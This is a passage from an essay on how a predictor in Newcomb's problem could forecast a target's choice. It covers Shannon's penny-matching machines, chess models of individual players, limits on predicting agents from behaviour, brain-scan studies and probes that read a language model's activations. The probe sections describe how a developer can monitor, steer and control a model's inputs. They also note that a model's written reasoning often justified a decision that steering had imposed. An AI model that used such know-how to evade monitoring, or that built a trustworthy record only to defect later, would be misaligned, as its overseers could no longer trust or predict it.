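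The target's decision may still be predictable if the target decides before simulating the predictor. In Drescher's problem, the target might be unable to prove quickly that the forecast is one-boxing, yet able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will forecast this. If it finds the second proof early, it takes one box immediately, without simulating the predictor. This takes few steps, so a weak predictor may be able to follow them.

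Slepnev asked whether the predictor would foresee two-boxing if the target takes both boxes as soon as it learns of a favourable forecast. Another reader objected that a target that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length must find the forecast, since running the predictor is itself a proof of what it does. Nesov replied that the target never searches that far, because the limit on the diagonal step is tiny compared with the computation the target could do.

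His answer shows that the repair, like Demski's, relies on the target deciding before it knows the forecast. The diagonal step is a definite way to keep the forecast open for a while, but it doesn't guarantee that the target will find the useful conditional proof in that time. Nesov left open whether a program can reliably stay unpredictable in one sense and predictable in the other.

### Whether the problem is fair

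A post by Chris Leong, listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page, asks in its title whether the problem is "fair". Decision theorists usually call a problem fair if an agent's reward depends on what it chooses, or would choose, and not on how it reaches that choice. A problem that pays $1,000,000 to anyone who does not follow updateless decision theory is unfair, so failing to win the money is not evidence against the theory.

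Drescher's problem is not unfair in this way. The predictor leaves the box empty because it foresees two-boxing. It would fill the box for a target with any decision theory if it could tell that the target would take only one box.

The complaint is stronger against the proof-search model, in which the predictor also leaves the box empty if it finds no proof either way. Suppose two targets both take one box, the first by a simple rule and the second after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The first receives $1,000,000 and the second receives nothing, though they made the same choice.

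But every imperfect predictor sometimes treats two one-boxers differently, and Newcomb's problem still works if the predictor is skilled enough. A target that expects a weak predictor can also respond by choosing in a way that the predictor can follow. And even if the problem is unfair to the target, the predictor still forecasts Drescher's two-boxer correctly.

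## Predicting from records of the target's past behaviour

A predictor that can't obtain the target's program may still know what the target did before. Neyman and Spencer showed that learning a target from its moves alone can take an enormous machine, but people are much easier to learn because few of them randomize their choices. In the 1950s, two researchers at Bell Labs showed that a machine needs very little memory to exploit this.

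### Two penny-matching machines

The first machine, which David Hagelbarger built from relays (electrically operated switches), played matching pennies against people, trying to show the same side of the coin as its opponent. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment, which would be useful to the telephone industry because its customers' needs change. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) sets out the machine's rules in detail.

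SEER sorted every moment of the game into one of eight situations, according to three facts: whether it had won or lost the play before last, whether it then repeated its move or changed it, and whether it won or lost the last play. For each situation it stored two things. One was a counter that went up by one when repeating its last move would have won and down by one when changing would have won, and that could not go beyond +3 or −3. The other was whether SEER had won its last two plays in that situation. It then chose its move as follows:

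- If it had won both of those plays, it followed the counter.
- If it had won one, it followed the counter with odds of three to one.
- If it had lost both, it played at random.

SEER won 5,218 (53.3%) of the 9,795 plays against people that Hagelbarger counted. It would have won about 4,898 by chance alone, and the surplus of 320 is more than six standard deviations.

Claude Shannon built a simpler machine with about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, defined from the human player's point of view, and for each one it remembered only whether the player had switched sides or stayed on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. This took 16 bits of memory, two for each situation. A South China Morning Post review of William Poundstone's book on prediction reports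 that the machine beat all comers.

Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) describes a version in which the machine, like Newcomb's predictor, secretly settles on its guess before the person moves a lever left or right. Shannon remarked in his memo, partly reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that his approach was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's than to John von Neumann's. Von Neumann's theory of games recommends showing heads and tails at random with equal probability, which guarantees an even result. A schoolboy in Poe's *The Purloined Letter* wins at a similar game by working out how his opponent thinks.

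The builders also connected the two machines through an umpire machine and had them play each other for several thousand games, which Shannon's smaller machine won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software, SEER was ahead in three of ten matches after 50 plays but had lost all ten after 200, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Hagelbarger credited the smaller machine's "agility", probably meaning how quickly it changes its predictions. Shannon's machine reverses its guess after two contrary results, whereas a SEER counter that has reached +3 needs four before it points the other way.

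### How a counter learns a habit

Suppose a player switches between heads and tails 65% of the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In the long run she shows heads as often as tails, so counting her heads does not help the predictor. A counter that adds one for each switch and subtracts one for each repeat rises by 0.3 a round on average. Once it is above zero, the predictor should bet that she will switch, and it will then be right 65% of the time. This is real predictive skill, because the forecast changes with her choices. The predictor forecasts heads in 65% of the rounds in which she shows heads and in 35% of those in which she shows tails, and the difference of 0.3 is its skill.

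The number of rounds needed to be sure that the habit is real depends on how strong it is. If she chose by tossing a fair coin, the share of switches over n rounds would typically differ from 50% by one standard error, which is 0.5/√n. For 100 rounds this is 5 percentage points, so an observed 65% is three standard errors above chance, and a fair coin would produce a share that high only about once in 700 attempts. Reaching three standard errors takes (3 × 0.5/b)² rounds, where b is the difference between her switching rate and one half. A habit of switching 55% of the time would take 900 rounds.

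The predictor can start betting long before it is sure. After 11 rounds, there is already an 85% chance that most of the player's moves have been switches, and a wrong bet loses only one round.

Shannon's machine needs even less evidence but is less accurate. This player's last two moves in a given situation were both switches 42.25% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). The machine then bets on a switch and is right 65% of the time. Her last two moves were both repeats 12.25% of the time, and the machine then bets on a repeat and is right 35% of the time. In the remaining 45.5% of cases it guesses at random. Altogether it is right 54.5% of the time.

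| Method of guessing | Right in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always heads | 50% |
| Shannon's rule | 54.5% |
| Following a counter that stops at +3 and −3 | about 62% |
| Following a counter with no stops | 65% |

The counter with no stops does best only because this player never changes her habit. If she reversed it after 100 rounds, the counter would stand at about 30 and take another 100 rounds to return to zero. Until then, the predictor would be right 35% of the time. The stops in SEER limited the influence of old results, so it could adapt to a new habit within a few plays.

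A longer memory can still be useful if the predictor looks for more complicated patterns. Breazu and colleagues wrote a program that finds the longest recent run of moves and results that has occurred before in the game, and predicts that the opponent will continue as it did on the earlier occasions. Over 200 plays it beat SEER by 112.6 to 87.4 on average and Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3. It usually beat people too, but Breazu and colleagues left out those scores because they varied too much from person to person.

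Habits of this kind also cast doubt on some brain-scan studies reported to predict a person's choice, since the scans may only reflect past responses.

A player who knows how Shannon's machine works can beat it. When she has done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicts she will do it again, so she does the opposite and always wins. The next time that situation comes up, her last two moves there differ, so the machine guesses at random. She then repeats her last move there, which wins half the time and gives the machine two matching moves again. By alternating in this way she wins 75% of the plays. To do this she has to keep the machine's 16 bits in her head, in effect simulating her predictor. The calculation is small, but most people who play such a machine don't know the rules or can't keep up.

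### Rock-paper-scissors and language models

*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines several simple models, each of which predicts the opponent's next move from a different number of past rounds. In every round, the program follows whichever model has done best recently. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 people and beat more than 95% of them.

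Such a program begins each match with no data on its opponent. Slaw's *The Friday Fillip* describes an online version that offers a choice between a "novice", which learns only from the current player, and a "smart" one, which starts with over 200,000 rounds played by other people. Other people's habits help with the first few guesses, but the program can learn how the player differs from them only from her own moves.

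Language models are also poor at being random. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7 when asked for a coin toss, the result is random but biased. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *How Random is Random?*, asked models for sequences of coin tosses and compared the results with known human biases. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed nearly every bias tested, often more strongly than people do, while the older and generally weaker GPT-3.5 was closer to random. So a more capable model is not always less predictable. All three models are now old, and any model that can run a program can use a random number generator instead.

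Unlike a habit of switching, a bias towards one side gives a predictor no skill beyond the base rate on a single target. If a model answers "heads" 70% of the time in no particular order, a predictor who knows this will always forecast heads and be right 70% of the time. A record of such a bias becomes useful when the predictor faces many targets with different biases.

### Records of box choices

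The earlier mixed population shows the difference. Half its targets take one box with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Suppose the predictor has seen each target face the same problem a few times and forecasts whatever the target did most often.

| Past choices on record | Forecasts that are right | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.80 |

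The predictor can use a record of the target's past choices without a theory of why anybody takes one box. One remembered choice gives it a skill of 0.64, the same as running a copy of the target once with a fresh random seed, because both are a single draw from the same probabilities. Nine choices identify the kind of target almost perfectly, but a longer record could not raise the skill above 0.8, because the remaining uncertainty comes from each target's own randomness.

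But a target that knows about the record has a reason to shape it. If the predictor fills the box for anyone who has mostly one-boxed so far, one-boxing now causes the box to be filled in later rounds, so even a follower of causal decision theory will one-box. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so the same target takes both boxes. The predictor would get this choice wrong despite having a long, consistent record. A con artist does the same by repaying several small loans before disappearing with a large one.

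### Playing strength and predictive skill

Chess provides the clearest evidence that a predictor doesn't have to be good at what the target does. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compares how often the moves preferred by different chess programs matched the moves that human players made in online games. Stockfish, an open-source program, is far stronger than any person. Leela is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Maia, which plays like an amateur, is a set of nine programs built by the researchers. It has the same kind of neural network as Leela, but they trained each program to predict the move a person made, using millions of games by players at a given level.

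| Program | Trained or built to find | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | The best move | about 33% to 41% |
| Leela | The best move | at most about 46% |
| Maia | The move a person would play | up to about 52% |

Stockfish matched stronger players' moves more often, because stronger players find the best move more often. Maia's advantage came from predicting mistakes, which a program looking for the best move can't do. Each version of Maia was also most accurate on players near the level it was trained on, so Maia predicted how players of different strengths would choose differently in the same position. Allie, a 2024 program, matched about 56% of moves on a different set of games. All these match rates are far above chance.

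Maia was trained on games from thousands of people, so it predicts how players at a given skill level play on average. Its developers then continued training copies of Maia on the games of individual players with long records, one copy per player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022) reports that this raised the match rate for the player by about four to five percentage points. Each personal model improved predictions only for its own player, and the models could also identify who had played a given set of games. Both results suggest that the models had learned something about the individual, and had not merely become better at predicting chess players in general.

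This took about 5,000 games for each player until *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cut the requirement to 20, which a strong amateur might play in a weekend. The program started from players whose styles it had already modelled and adjusted from there.

A personal model that predicts a player's moves correctly a little over half the time still gets many wrong. The chess records also come from people who didn't know anyone was forecasting their moves. A player who knew about the model could prepare a surprise, as professionals do when they expect an opponent to have studied their games.

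### When the setting changes

A record shows what the target did in the situations it has met, and the predictor may need a forecast for a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how much an observer can deduce in that case. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, make assumptions that are generous to the observer:

1. The agent acts as if it had a world model, a causal account of how one thing in its surroundings affects another.
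2. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model, and the observer can measure the utility.
3. The agent is "grounded" in the familiar setting, meaning that its beliefs about what each action leads to there are correct.
4. The observer has seen the results of every available action in the familiar setting.

They call the agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the action ruled out is the dangerous one. The two notions are equivalent when there are only two options, as in Newcomb's problem, because ruling out one leaves the other.

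Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and aims to make as many patients well as possible. Of every 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. The record shows how many would recover under each treatment:

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 patients with that blood pressure | 20 | 40 |
| 60 other patients | 20 | 20 |

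A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system prefer? Nothing changes for 40 of the patients, and B cures all of them while A cures half. The other 60 have never had that blood pressure, so either treatment might cure anywhere from none to all of them. B could therefore cure between 40 and 100 patients, and A between 20 and 80.

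In the worst case for B, B cures 40 patients in 100 and A cures 80, so B trails by 40. In the worst case for A, A cures 20 and B cures 100, so A trails by 80. These are the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 that Bellot and colleagues derive. They also construct two complete world models that fit the record exactly. In one, 20 patients recover with A and 80 with B. In the other, 80 recover with A and 40 with B. The system could have either model and would have behaved the same in the past, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

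The result depends on how common the new condition was in the record. In the simplest case, with no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

P(condition and recovery under B) > P(condition and recovery under A) + 1 − P(condition).

The left side is B's worst case and the right side is A's best case. The condition fails in the example because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. Suppose instead that 90 patients in 100 already had the right blood pressure, and that 80 of them recovered with B and 45 with A. The condition then holds because 0.8 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1, so the observer can be certain that the system will choose B.

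If the new condition never occurred in the record, P(condition) is zero and the observer can't rule out any action. The same is true if the agent learns that something will change but the observer doesn't know how the agent will interpret the change. There is a proof that in that case no record, however long, excludes any action.

Several kinds of extra information narrow the bounds. The most useful is a record of the agent's behaviour in more than one setting, provided that the agent is grounded in all of them. Fewer world models then fit everything the observer has seen, so the bounds are at least as tight. Greater competence can therefore make an agent easier to predict. If the agent also had correct beliefs about the new setting, it would choose the best action there, and an observer who knew the setting could work out which action that was.

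Knowing some facts about the new setting can also help, though not always enough. For a medical system moved to older patients, 90% of whom had the blood pressure in question compared with 40% of the original patients, the proven bounds were −0.55 and −1. Tighter bounds are possible, so the system may be more predictable than these indicate.

Weakening the assumptions loosens the bounds gradually. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a recovery, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known connection between the system's idea of health and the recorded measure, the record is no use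 for prediction.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar setting. By one definition, a decision about a person is fair if they would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of behaviour can show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, because every record is compatible with the agent believing they are fair. This limit often doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do, but it matters for understanding why the agent does it.

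Because of these limits, a predictor that has watched a target choose only when the hidden prize was $10 can't prove anything about what the target will do when the prize is a million dollars. But the theorems concern certainty across every world model that fits the record, including far-fetched ones, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't need certainty. It can bet, just as most people in the medical example would bet on B, which did better both overall and among the patients with the relevant blood pressure.

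A bet of this kind is good only if targets usually carry their habits over to the new setting, and the theorems don't establish that they do. Two targets can have identical records of one-boxing for $10, but the one that did it out of conviction will probably one-box for a million dollars, while the one that did it to build a reputation will not.

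## Reading the target's internal state before it decides

Two targets with identical records of one-boxing may differ inside, and a predictor that can look inside may be able to tell them apart. This predictor measures the process that will produce the choice while that process is still running, as Nozick's graduate student did when he measured the state of the chooser's brain. The predictor doesn't have to reason about the boxes or know how the target reasons about them. It can proceed as follows:

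1. Take a measurement before each of many choices, and note what the target then chose.
2. Fit a rule that turns the measurement into a forecast. The simplest kind multiplies each measured number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off.
3. Check the rule on choices that played no part in fitting it.
4. Take the same measurement before the choice that matters, and apply the rule.

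Predicting a decision from the target's internal state takes a few moments of arithmetic, whereas a simulation has to run the target's calculation to the end. But the method works only if the measurement already contains some sign of the outcome.

### Brain activity before a button press

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked people in a brain scanner to choose freely between a left and a right button. The participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second, pressed one of the buttons when they felt the urge, and afterwards picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they made up their minds. In 88.6% of cases, the decision time they reported fell within the last second before the press.

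Pattern-recognition software could forecast the choice of button from signals recorded in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, seven seconds before the reported decision. The scanner tracked blood oxygen, which responds slowly to nerve cell activity, so the activity itself may have come up to ten seconds before the decision. The region was no more active overall during this period, so the forecast depended on the spatial pattern of the signals.

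The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of forecasts of which button a person will press at 55% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. If a predictor is right 60% of the time about both buttons, its skill is 0.2, which would be more than enough for Newcomb's problem if people chose boxes the way they choose buttons.

Electrodes inside the brain give a sharper signal. *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex* (Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman, 2011) reports recordings of 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient watched a clock hand, pressed a key whenever they felt the urge, and then reported where the hand had been when the urge began. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, software could distinguish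 the activity leading up to a decision from earlier activity. At 0.7 seconds before the reported urge, it was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had pooled these neurons from several patients as if they belonged to one brain. In one session, 37 neurons recorded together gave 73% accuracy half a second before the urge.

These percentages are for predicting whether a press is coming, but Newcomb's predictor has to know which option the target will take. Fried and colleagues tested this with three additional patients, who chose between their left and right hands. The forecasts were well above chance, but the sample is very small. In a conference abstract, Jeay Bizot (2023) reports that electrical signs of preparation began at least a second before a spontaneous press, but that software could not predict which option the person would choose until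 just before the movement.

### What the previous press predicts

People are poor at producing random sequences, a weakness that Shannon's penny-matching machine exploited. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the button experiment with 20 students and no scanner. They trained software to forecast each press from the one before it.

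| Forecast of a left or right press from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Brain scan, Soon and colleagues | 60% |
| Brain scan in a replication, Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* | 57% |
| Previous press, 12 students with roughly balanced presses | 61.6% |
| Previous press, 19 of the 20 students | 55.4% |

The 12 students are the fairer comparison, because the scanner study also kept only participants who pressed the two buttons about equally often, which excluded 24 of 36. The result for 19 students was not reliably different from chance. In a similar task, where people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, the previous choice predicted the next one 64.1% of the time. *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) raises the same objection to a later scanner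 study of adding and subtracting, which reported 60% accuracy up to four seconds before participants were aware of their decision.

The critics suggest that the scans may pick up traces of the previous press. Balancing the data does not remove the problem. If a participant pressed left 12 times and right 20 times, researchers can keep 12 of each, but most of the presses just before these will still be right presses. Software that detected the previous press could then use it to predict the next one.

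Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that the previous press predicts the next 62% to 64% of the time in their data, but argue that traces of the previous press could not explain the scanner results. Suppose the figure is 63%, and the scan reveals the previous press with probability d. A forecast based only on this would be right with probability 0.63d + 0.37(1 − d). To reach 60%, d would have to be about 0.88, so the scan would have to reveal the previous press far better than the next one. But when the researchers trained the software to identify the previous press from the same signals, it found no usable information.

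This reply deals well with leftover traces, and Lages and Jaworska had said that their results were not enough to dismiss the scanner findings. But a predictor who remembers only the last press does about as well as one with a scanner. The scan could still add something if the two methods' errors are independent. Forecasts on which both methods agreed would then be right about 70% of the time.

### Probes in language models

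A developer can observe a language model's internal state much better than a scanner can observe a brain's. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of its neural network computes a long list of numbers called activations. The developer can copy these without affecting what the model does next, which comes close to Popper's one-way membrane. A probe is a small classifier, usually a weighted sum like the one described above, that uses activations to forecast something about the model.

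A reasoning model processes the whole prompt, then writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from just before the reasoning begins to predict whether the model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two tool-use benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

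They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random case in which the model calls a tool gets a higher score than a random case in which it doesn't. Guessing or always giving the same forecast scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dropped sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end. Forecasts made before the reasoning agreed with those made at its end more than 80% of the time, and the late forecasts almost always matched what the model did.

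A steering test checked whether the early state helps to cause the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activations in cases with a tool call and subtracted the average in cases without one. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, on 100 new examples for each direction. At the strongest setting, many decisions changed:

| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
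|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. When steering did change a decision, the model's written reasoning often justified the new one. For example, when a user asked for a song and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered Qwen model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. But the researchers steered the model both before and during its reasoning, so the test does not show that steering only beforehand would have changed the final decision.

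In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used a probe of Llama 3.1-8B's internal state to forecast its final answers when it wrote an explanation before answering. The probe matched the model's answer 88% of the time on one set of science questions, but did much worse on other sets. They then let the probe abstain when its confidence fell below a cut-off chosen to aim for 90% accuracy, and it made forecasts for an average of 37% of multiple-choice questions. When the task was to forecast whether the model would refuse a request, the probe made forecasts for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless ones, and for as few as 15% in a set that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions.

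Newcomb's predictor can't abstain, but it can fill the box whenever the probe is unsure, as it could for targets it didn't simulate. Coverage is the fraction of targets for which the probe makes a forecast. If those forecasts are 90% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, and the probe is unsure equally often about each, the predictor's skill is 0.8 times the coverage. Even 15% coverage then gives a skill of 0.12.

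### Comparison with a forecaster who sees only the prompt

The probe may predict no better than a careful reader of the prompt could. In some of the BFCL examples, none of the available tools fit the request, so anyone can guess that a competent model won't call one. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with such a reader. Ashok and May compare their probes with chance, but someone who knew the right answers would often predict the model's answers too.

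Two papers on predicting success make a comparison with simpler signals. They forecast whether a model will solve a problem, not which option it will choose. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probed models before they wrote anything and compared the probes with two rules that used only the question, one based on its words and one on its length. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B can reason at three levels of effort, and on mathematics problems the AUROC scores were:

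| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe beat both rules at every level, but its lead over the rule based on the question's words fell from 0.10 to 0.06. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone beat the linear probe in one setting, by 0.73 to 0.68. Counting words is also a crude way to read a question, and a person or another language model might predict better from the same text.

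David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed the internal states of two eight-billion-parameter models to forecast whether their answers would be correct. After the models had written four tokens of reasoning, the forecasts scored 0.84 and were right 76% of the time. A rule based on the model's uncertainty about its next token and the length of its text so far scored at most 0.59 after eight tokens. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones, so forecasting its success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would be right 76.5% of the time. The probe still seems to detect more than difficulty, since it scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones.

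This comparison matters for Newcomb's problem because a model's activations before its first token depend only on its weights and the prompt. If one model receives the same prompt 100 times, the probe makes the same forecast each time, and any differences between the 100 choices come from random sampling afterwards. A probe can therefore predict differences in choice only between wordings, situations or models. The experiments varied the prompt and mostly trained a separate probe for each model, so they don't show that one probe could distinguish one-boxing models from two-boxing ones.

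### Larger models and longer reasoning

Ashok and May compared versions of Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that probes worked better on the larger models. They suggest that a more powerful model represents the relevant information in a form that is easier to read. If this trend continues, a simple predictor with access to the target's activations would do better as the target became more intelligent. All the models in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends.

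Longer reasoning, by contrast, seems to make a model harder to forecast. When GPT-OSS-20B thinks for longer with the same weights, it solves more problems but becomes less predictable. The two rules that used only the question also lost accuracy, so part of the decline may come from the outcome becoming harder to predict by any method. A probe that can combine activations in non-linear ways fell to 0.67 at medium effort but recovered to 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in the early state in a form that a weighted sum misses. Ashok and May also found that their probes did slightly worse when the model's output was longer.

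David warns against reading too much into such declines. In his experiment, the score dropped as the reasoning went on because the model had already finished the easy problems and only the hard ones were left. This cannot explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, which was tested on the same problems at each level of effort.

### How much warning the predictor needs

If the predictor may fill the box just before the choice, and the box is an entry in a bank's computer, a second's warning may be enough. But if the contents have to be settled before the target starts deliberating, the predictor has to measure the target before then too. If a person thinks about the boxes for five minutes, a scanner that gives ten seconds' warning can predict the choice only after almost 97% of the thinking is done.

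Human experiments also rely on knowing when the decision happened. Researchers usually line up the recordings with the reported decision afterwards, but a predictor has to act before it knows when the decision will happen. In the scanner study, the timing of the press became predictable only about five seconds in advance, later than the choice of button. Newcomb's predictor can avoid this problem by announcing when the target has to choose. Soon and colleagues ran a control experiment of this kind, in which frontopolar signals predicted the button while participants were consciously choosing it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the signals came before awareness.

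The analysis also has to finish before the target decides. Hollmann, Rieger and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Decisions in Human Social Interactions Using Real-Time fMRI and Pattern Classification*, combined scanning with immediate classification because a negotiator would gain a great deal from knowing what the other side was likely to decide.

If the target is a language model, the predictor can pause it for as long as it likes without changing its reasoning. It can stop the computation once the model has processed the prompt, take a week to apply the probe and fill the box, and then let the model continue. In the tool experiments, the forecast came before the model wrote any reasoning, and models wrote several hundred tokens of it on average before deciding. Ashok and May found that probes on the first quarter of a question did little better than chance and that accuracy jumped near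 its last tokens, so the forecast could not have come much earlier. The prompt therefore can't truthfully say that the box is already full or empty, but it can say that the predictor will decide this before the model starts to reason.

### Whether the target changes its mind

An early state may reveal only an inclination, which a target with time to think could overcome. The review *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* interprets the neuron recordings this way. In its account, activity in favour of an action builds up, and the person has not decided until that activity crosses a threshold. Lages and Jaworska similarly suggest that participants may have held shifting intentions about the buttons and reported a decision only when they pressed one.

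An inclination may still be enough. Suppose a probe identifies the target's inclination correctly with probability q, and the target then reverses it with probability c, whichever way it was leaning. The forecast is right with probability q(1 − c) + (1 − q)c, and its skill is (2q − 1)(1 − 2c). For a probe with q = 0.9:

| Inclinations reversed | Forecast correct | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.80 |
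| One in five | 74% | 0.48 |
| Two in five | 58% | 0.16 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |

With the usual stakes, reconsideration has to reverse almost half of all inclinations before the forecast becomes useless.

The tool experiments suggest that reversals are less common than this, since the early and late forecasts agreed more than 80% of the time. Some of the disagreements may also be errors by the early probe rather than changes of mind. Early agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B, which Esakkiraja and colleagues tested as a supplement, than for the two smaller models. The steering results also show that reasoning often goes along with an inclination, though some decisions did not change even under strong steering. When the researchers tried to prevent tool calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the model used more than twice as much reasoning as before in the cases where it still called the tool.

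These decisions give a model little reason to reconsider, however. Little depends on which button it presses, and a request usually either needs a tool or doesn't. Newcomb's problem has serious arguments on both sides, and a target is more likely to switch from one box to two than the reverse. It may lean towards one box, then notice that the predictor has already acted and take both, as Drescher's target did after running its predictor. A probe that detected only the first inclination would therefore fill boxes for many targets that end up taking both.

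The predictor can allow for this by training the probe on final choices. If some kinds of target regularly talk themselves into taking both boxes, the probe can learn to predict this from whatever distinguishes them at the start. The training examples must include similar targets that had a similar amount of time to think. Training on final choices does not remove the problem, since the probes for GPT-OSS-20B were trained this way and still did worse as the reasoning grew longer.

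Some choices leave no early sign. If a mathematical program takes one box only if it can prove a conjecture, nothing in its state beforehand reveals whether it will find a proof. Ashok and May's probes were also close to chance at forecasting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, which they attribute to the model itself not knowing. To predict a target like this, the predictor has to go back to running a copy.

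## Controlling what the target sees and chooses between

Some targets leave no early sign of their choice, and running a copy of them may cost too much. The predictor can instead arrange the situation in which the target chooses. It may be able to control:

- Information: what the target sees and hears, including any forecast the predictor announces.
- Options and time: what the target can choose between, and how long it has.
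- Selection: which targets, and which occasions, the predictor makes forecasts about.

The developer of a language model can do all of this, since it writes the model's inputs and can reset the model. Stage magicians also control what people see and choose between, and psychologists have measured how well this works.

### Forced cards

Forcing is a magician's term for steering a spectator's choice without the spectator noticing. In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015) tested a force that works by controlling what people see and for how long. Jay Olson, who is also a professional magician, approached 119 people on campuses and streets in Vancouver, and all but one agreed to take part. He asked each of them to choose a card by glancing at one while he flipped through the deck, which took about half a second. One card, always the Two of Clubs, the Ten of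 Clubs or the Ten of Hearts, stayed in view longer than the rest and was probably the only one anybody could see clearly.

The researchers excluded practice trials and three trials that Olson had bungled, which left 105. In 103 of these (98%), the spectator chose the intended card, and 91% of those spectators said they had felt free to choose any card. When Olson asked 61 of them for their reasons, about half had none. A few said the card's bright colour had attracted them, even when the card was black.

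A computer version was much less effective. Forty-three students each watched 28 rapid series of 26 cards, in which one card stayed on screen for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. They chose the longest-lasting card 30% of the time, compared with about 4% expected by chance. Olson and colleagues suggest that the timing may have been wrong, or that the live trick depends heavily on the social situation. Several of the people in the street had felt nervous and under pressure, so some may have gone along with the magician.

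Controlling the options can make the target's choice irrelevant. *Would you be impressed*, an article about using the principles of magic in chatbots, describes a magician who asks a spectator which colour is "safe", red or black. If the spectator says red, the red cards are safe from the discard pile. If the spectator says black, the black cards are safe from being picked. The black cards are discarded either way, so the magician knows the outcome without foreseeing the answer. Newcomb's predictor can't use this trick, because it has to forecast the answer itself. But the rule against coin tosses, which Arbital's *Newcomb's problem* traces to Newcomb himself, does control the options by making a coin toss too costly.

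### Announcing the forecast

A defiant target can falsify any forecast it hears, but announcing a forecast can give the predictor power over other targets. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that a predictor can control a target by choosing which forecast to announce.

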